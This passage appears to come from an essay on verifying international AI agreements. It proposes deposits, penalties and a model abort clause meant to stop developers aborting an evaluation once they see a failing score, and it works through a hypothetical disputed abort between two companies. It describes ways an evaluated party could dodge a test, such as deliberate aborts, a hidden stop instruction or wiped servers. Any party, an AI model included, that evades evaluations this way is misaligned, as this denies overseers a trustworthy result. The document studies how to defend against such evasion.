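A penalty of 100 won't deter a developer that can refuse to pay it. Companies can mostly solve this by leaving a deposit with a third party before the run. The penalty needs to be proportionate to the interest it protects, because courts in some countries may refuse to enforce one that isn't.

No court could make a state pay, and a state might not trust anyone to hold its deposit. That leaves the threat to stop cooperating. In the example, each test leaves a compliant developer 3.8 better off. If it expects twenty more tests, it would lose 76 when the agreement ended, or less if it discounts the future. This loss is enough to make a developer with a 60 per cent chance of failing take the test. But a developer that has already seen a failing score would abort, because it would rather lose 76 than 100.

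The parties therefore depend more on who sees the score first. If the enclave sends it to both sides at once, the developer can't see a failing score before the other side does, and the threat of ending the deal may be enough to deter an abort. Weak penalties can work if the developer has little information on which to base an abort.

### A model abort clause

The clause below is for two developers who each host the test of their own model. Before the run, they fix the model, the questions and the seed, name a neutral examiner, and each deposit 150. During the run, the enclave sends both sides a signed count of the questions it has finished.

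1. Notice. If a run stops, the host tells the other party and the examiner within one hour. It preserves the server, the logs and the encrypted questions.
2. Time limit. The host has another server ready within 72 hours. The developer does not release the model until this procedure ends.
3. Retry. The developer repeats the run once without penalty, with the same model, questions and seed.
4. Explanation. If the retry also stops, each party has seven days to send the examiner its account of the cause and the records that support it.
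5. Neutral examination. The examiner has 14 days to inspect the servers, replay the questions and report the cause.
6. Consequence. The examiner's finding decides what happens next.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A fault that neither party could have prevented | A new run at shared cost |
| The evaluator's questions or code | The evaluator replaces them and pays for a new run; it loses 100 if it acted deliberately |
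| Carelessness by the developer | The developer loses 10 and pays for a new run |
| Cause unknown | The developer loses 100; the record says "no result" |
| A deliberate abort, or destroyed evidence | The developer loses 150; the record says so |

The consequence of an abort can be mild if the evaluation is run again, because the developer will face the same questions and seed. New questions are needed only if the evaluator's original ones were faulty, in which case the developer did not cause the abort. Any outcome that ends without a score must be at least as bad for the developer as failing. To prevent endless reruns, the agreement should treat a second finding of carelessness as an abort of unknown cause.

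The penalty for an unknown cause would rarely affect an honest developer. At a crash rate of 5 per cent, two independent crashes in a row happen once in 400 tests, and engineers with full access to their machines usually find the cause. The penalty also gives the developer a reason to keep good records, which the developer is best placed to do.

The test is recorded as "no result" because the developer failed to complete it, and nobody has established anything about the developer's model. In the terms of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, this failure is a procedural violation. It does not create a presumption that the developer broke the main rule, though the rival may still suspect that it did.

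Notice has to be quick because evidence disappears. UK AISI's software, for example, keeps its record of unsaved answers for only three days after a crash. The ban on releasing the model matters just as much, because the procedure can take more than three weeks. Without the ban, a developer could use that delay to get past its launch date.

### One disputed abort

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sign this agreement. Birch's test of Alder's model has 1,000 questions and should take 24 hours. After 19 hours, with 812 questions finished, the run stops. Alder gives notice within 40 minutes and blames a faulty chip. Birch is suspicious because Alder had planned to launch the model the following week.

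Two days later, Alder repeats the run on another server, and it again stops after 812 questions. A faulty chip can't explain this, since a random fault is very unlikely to stop a different machine at the same point. Alder now says that question 813 is a trap, while Birch says that Alder's code contains a hidden instruction to stop.

Both send their records to the examiner, who first replays the questions on a public model of similar size. That model finishes all 1,000, so question 813 does not crash every model. The examiner then gives question 813 to Alder's model in an enclave that has more memory and reports only the length of the answer. The model keeps writing until the memory is full. Alder's code set no limit on answer length, although Alder sets one in the version it plans to sell.

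The examiner finds that Alder was careless. Alder loses 10, adds the missing limit and pays for a new run. Birch checks that the limit is the only change to the code, and the run starts on day 25 with the same questions and seed. This time the model reaches the limit on question 813, and the answer counts as a failure because the model's own output was unusable. The run finishes, and both companies receive the score.

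Birch may still think Alder left out the limit on purpose. In that case, Alder faced the same questions despite paying for an extra run and launching its model more than three weeks late. If Alder had wiped the two servers before the examiner arrived, it would have lost 150, even if the cause had been an overly long answer.
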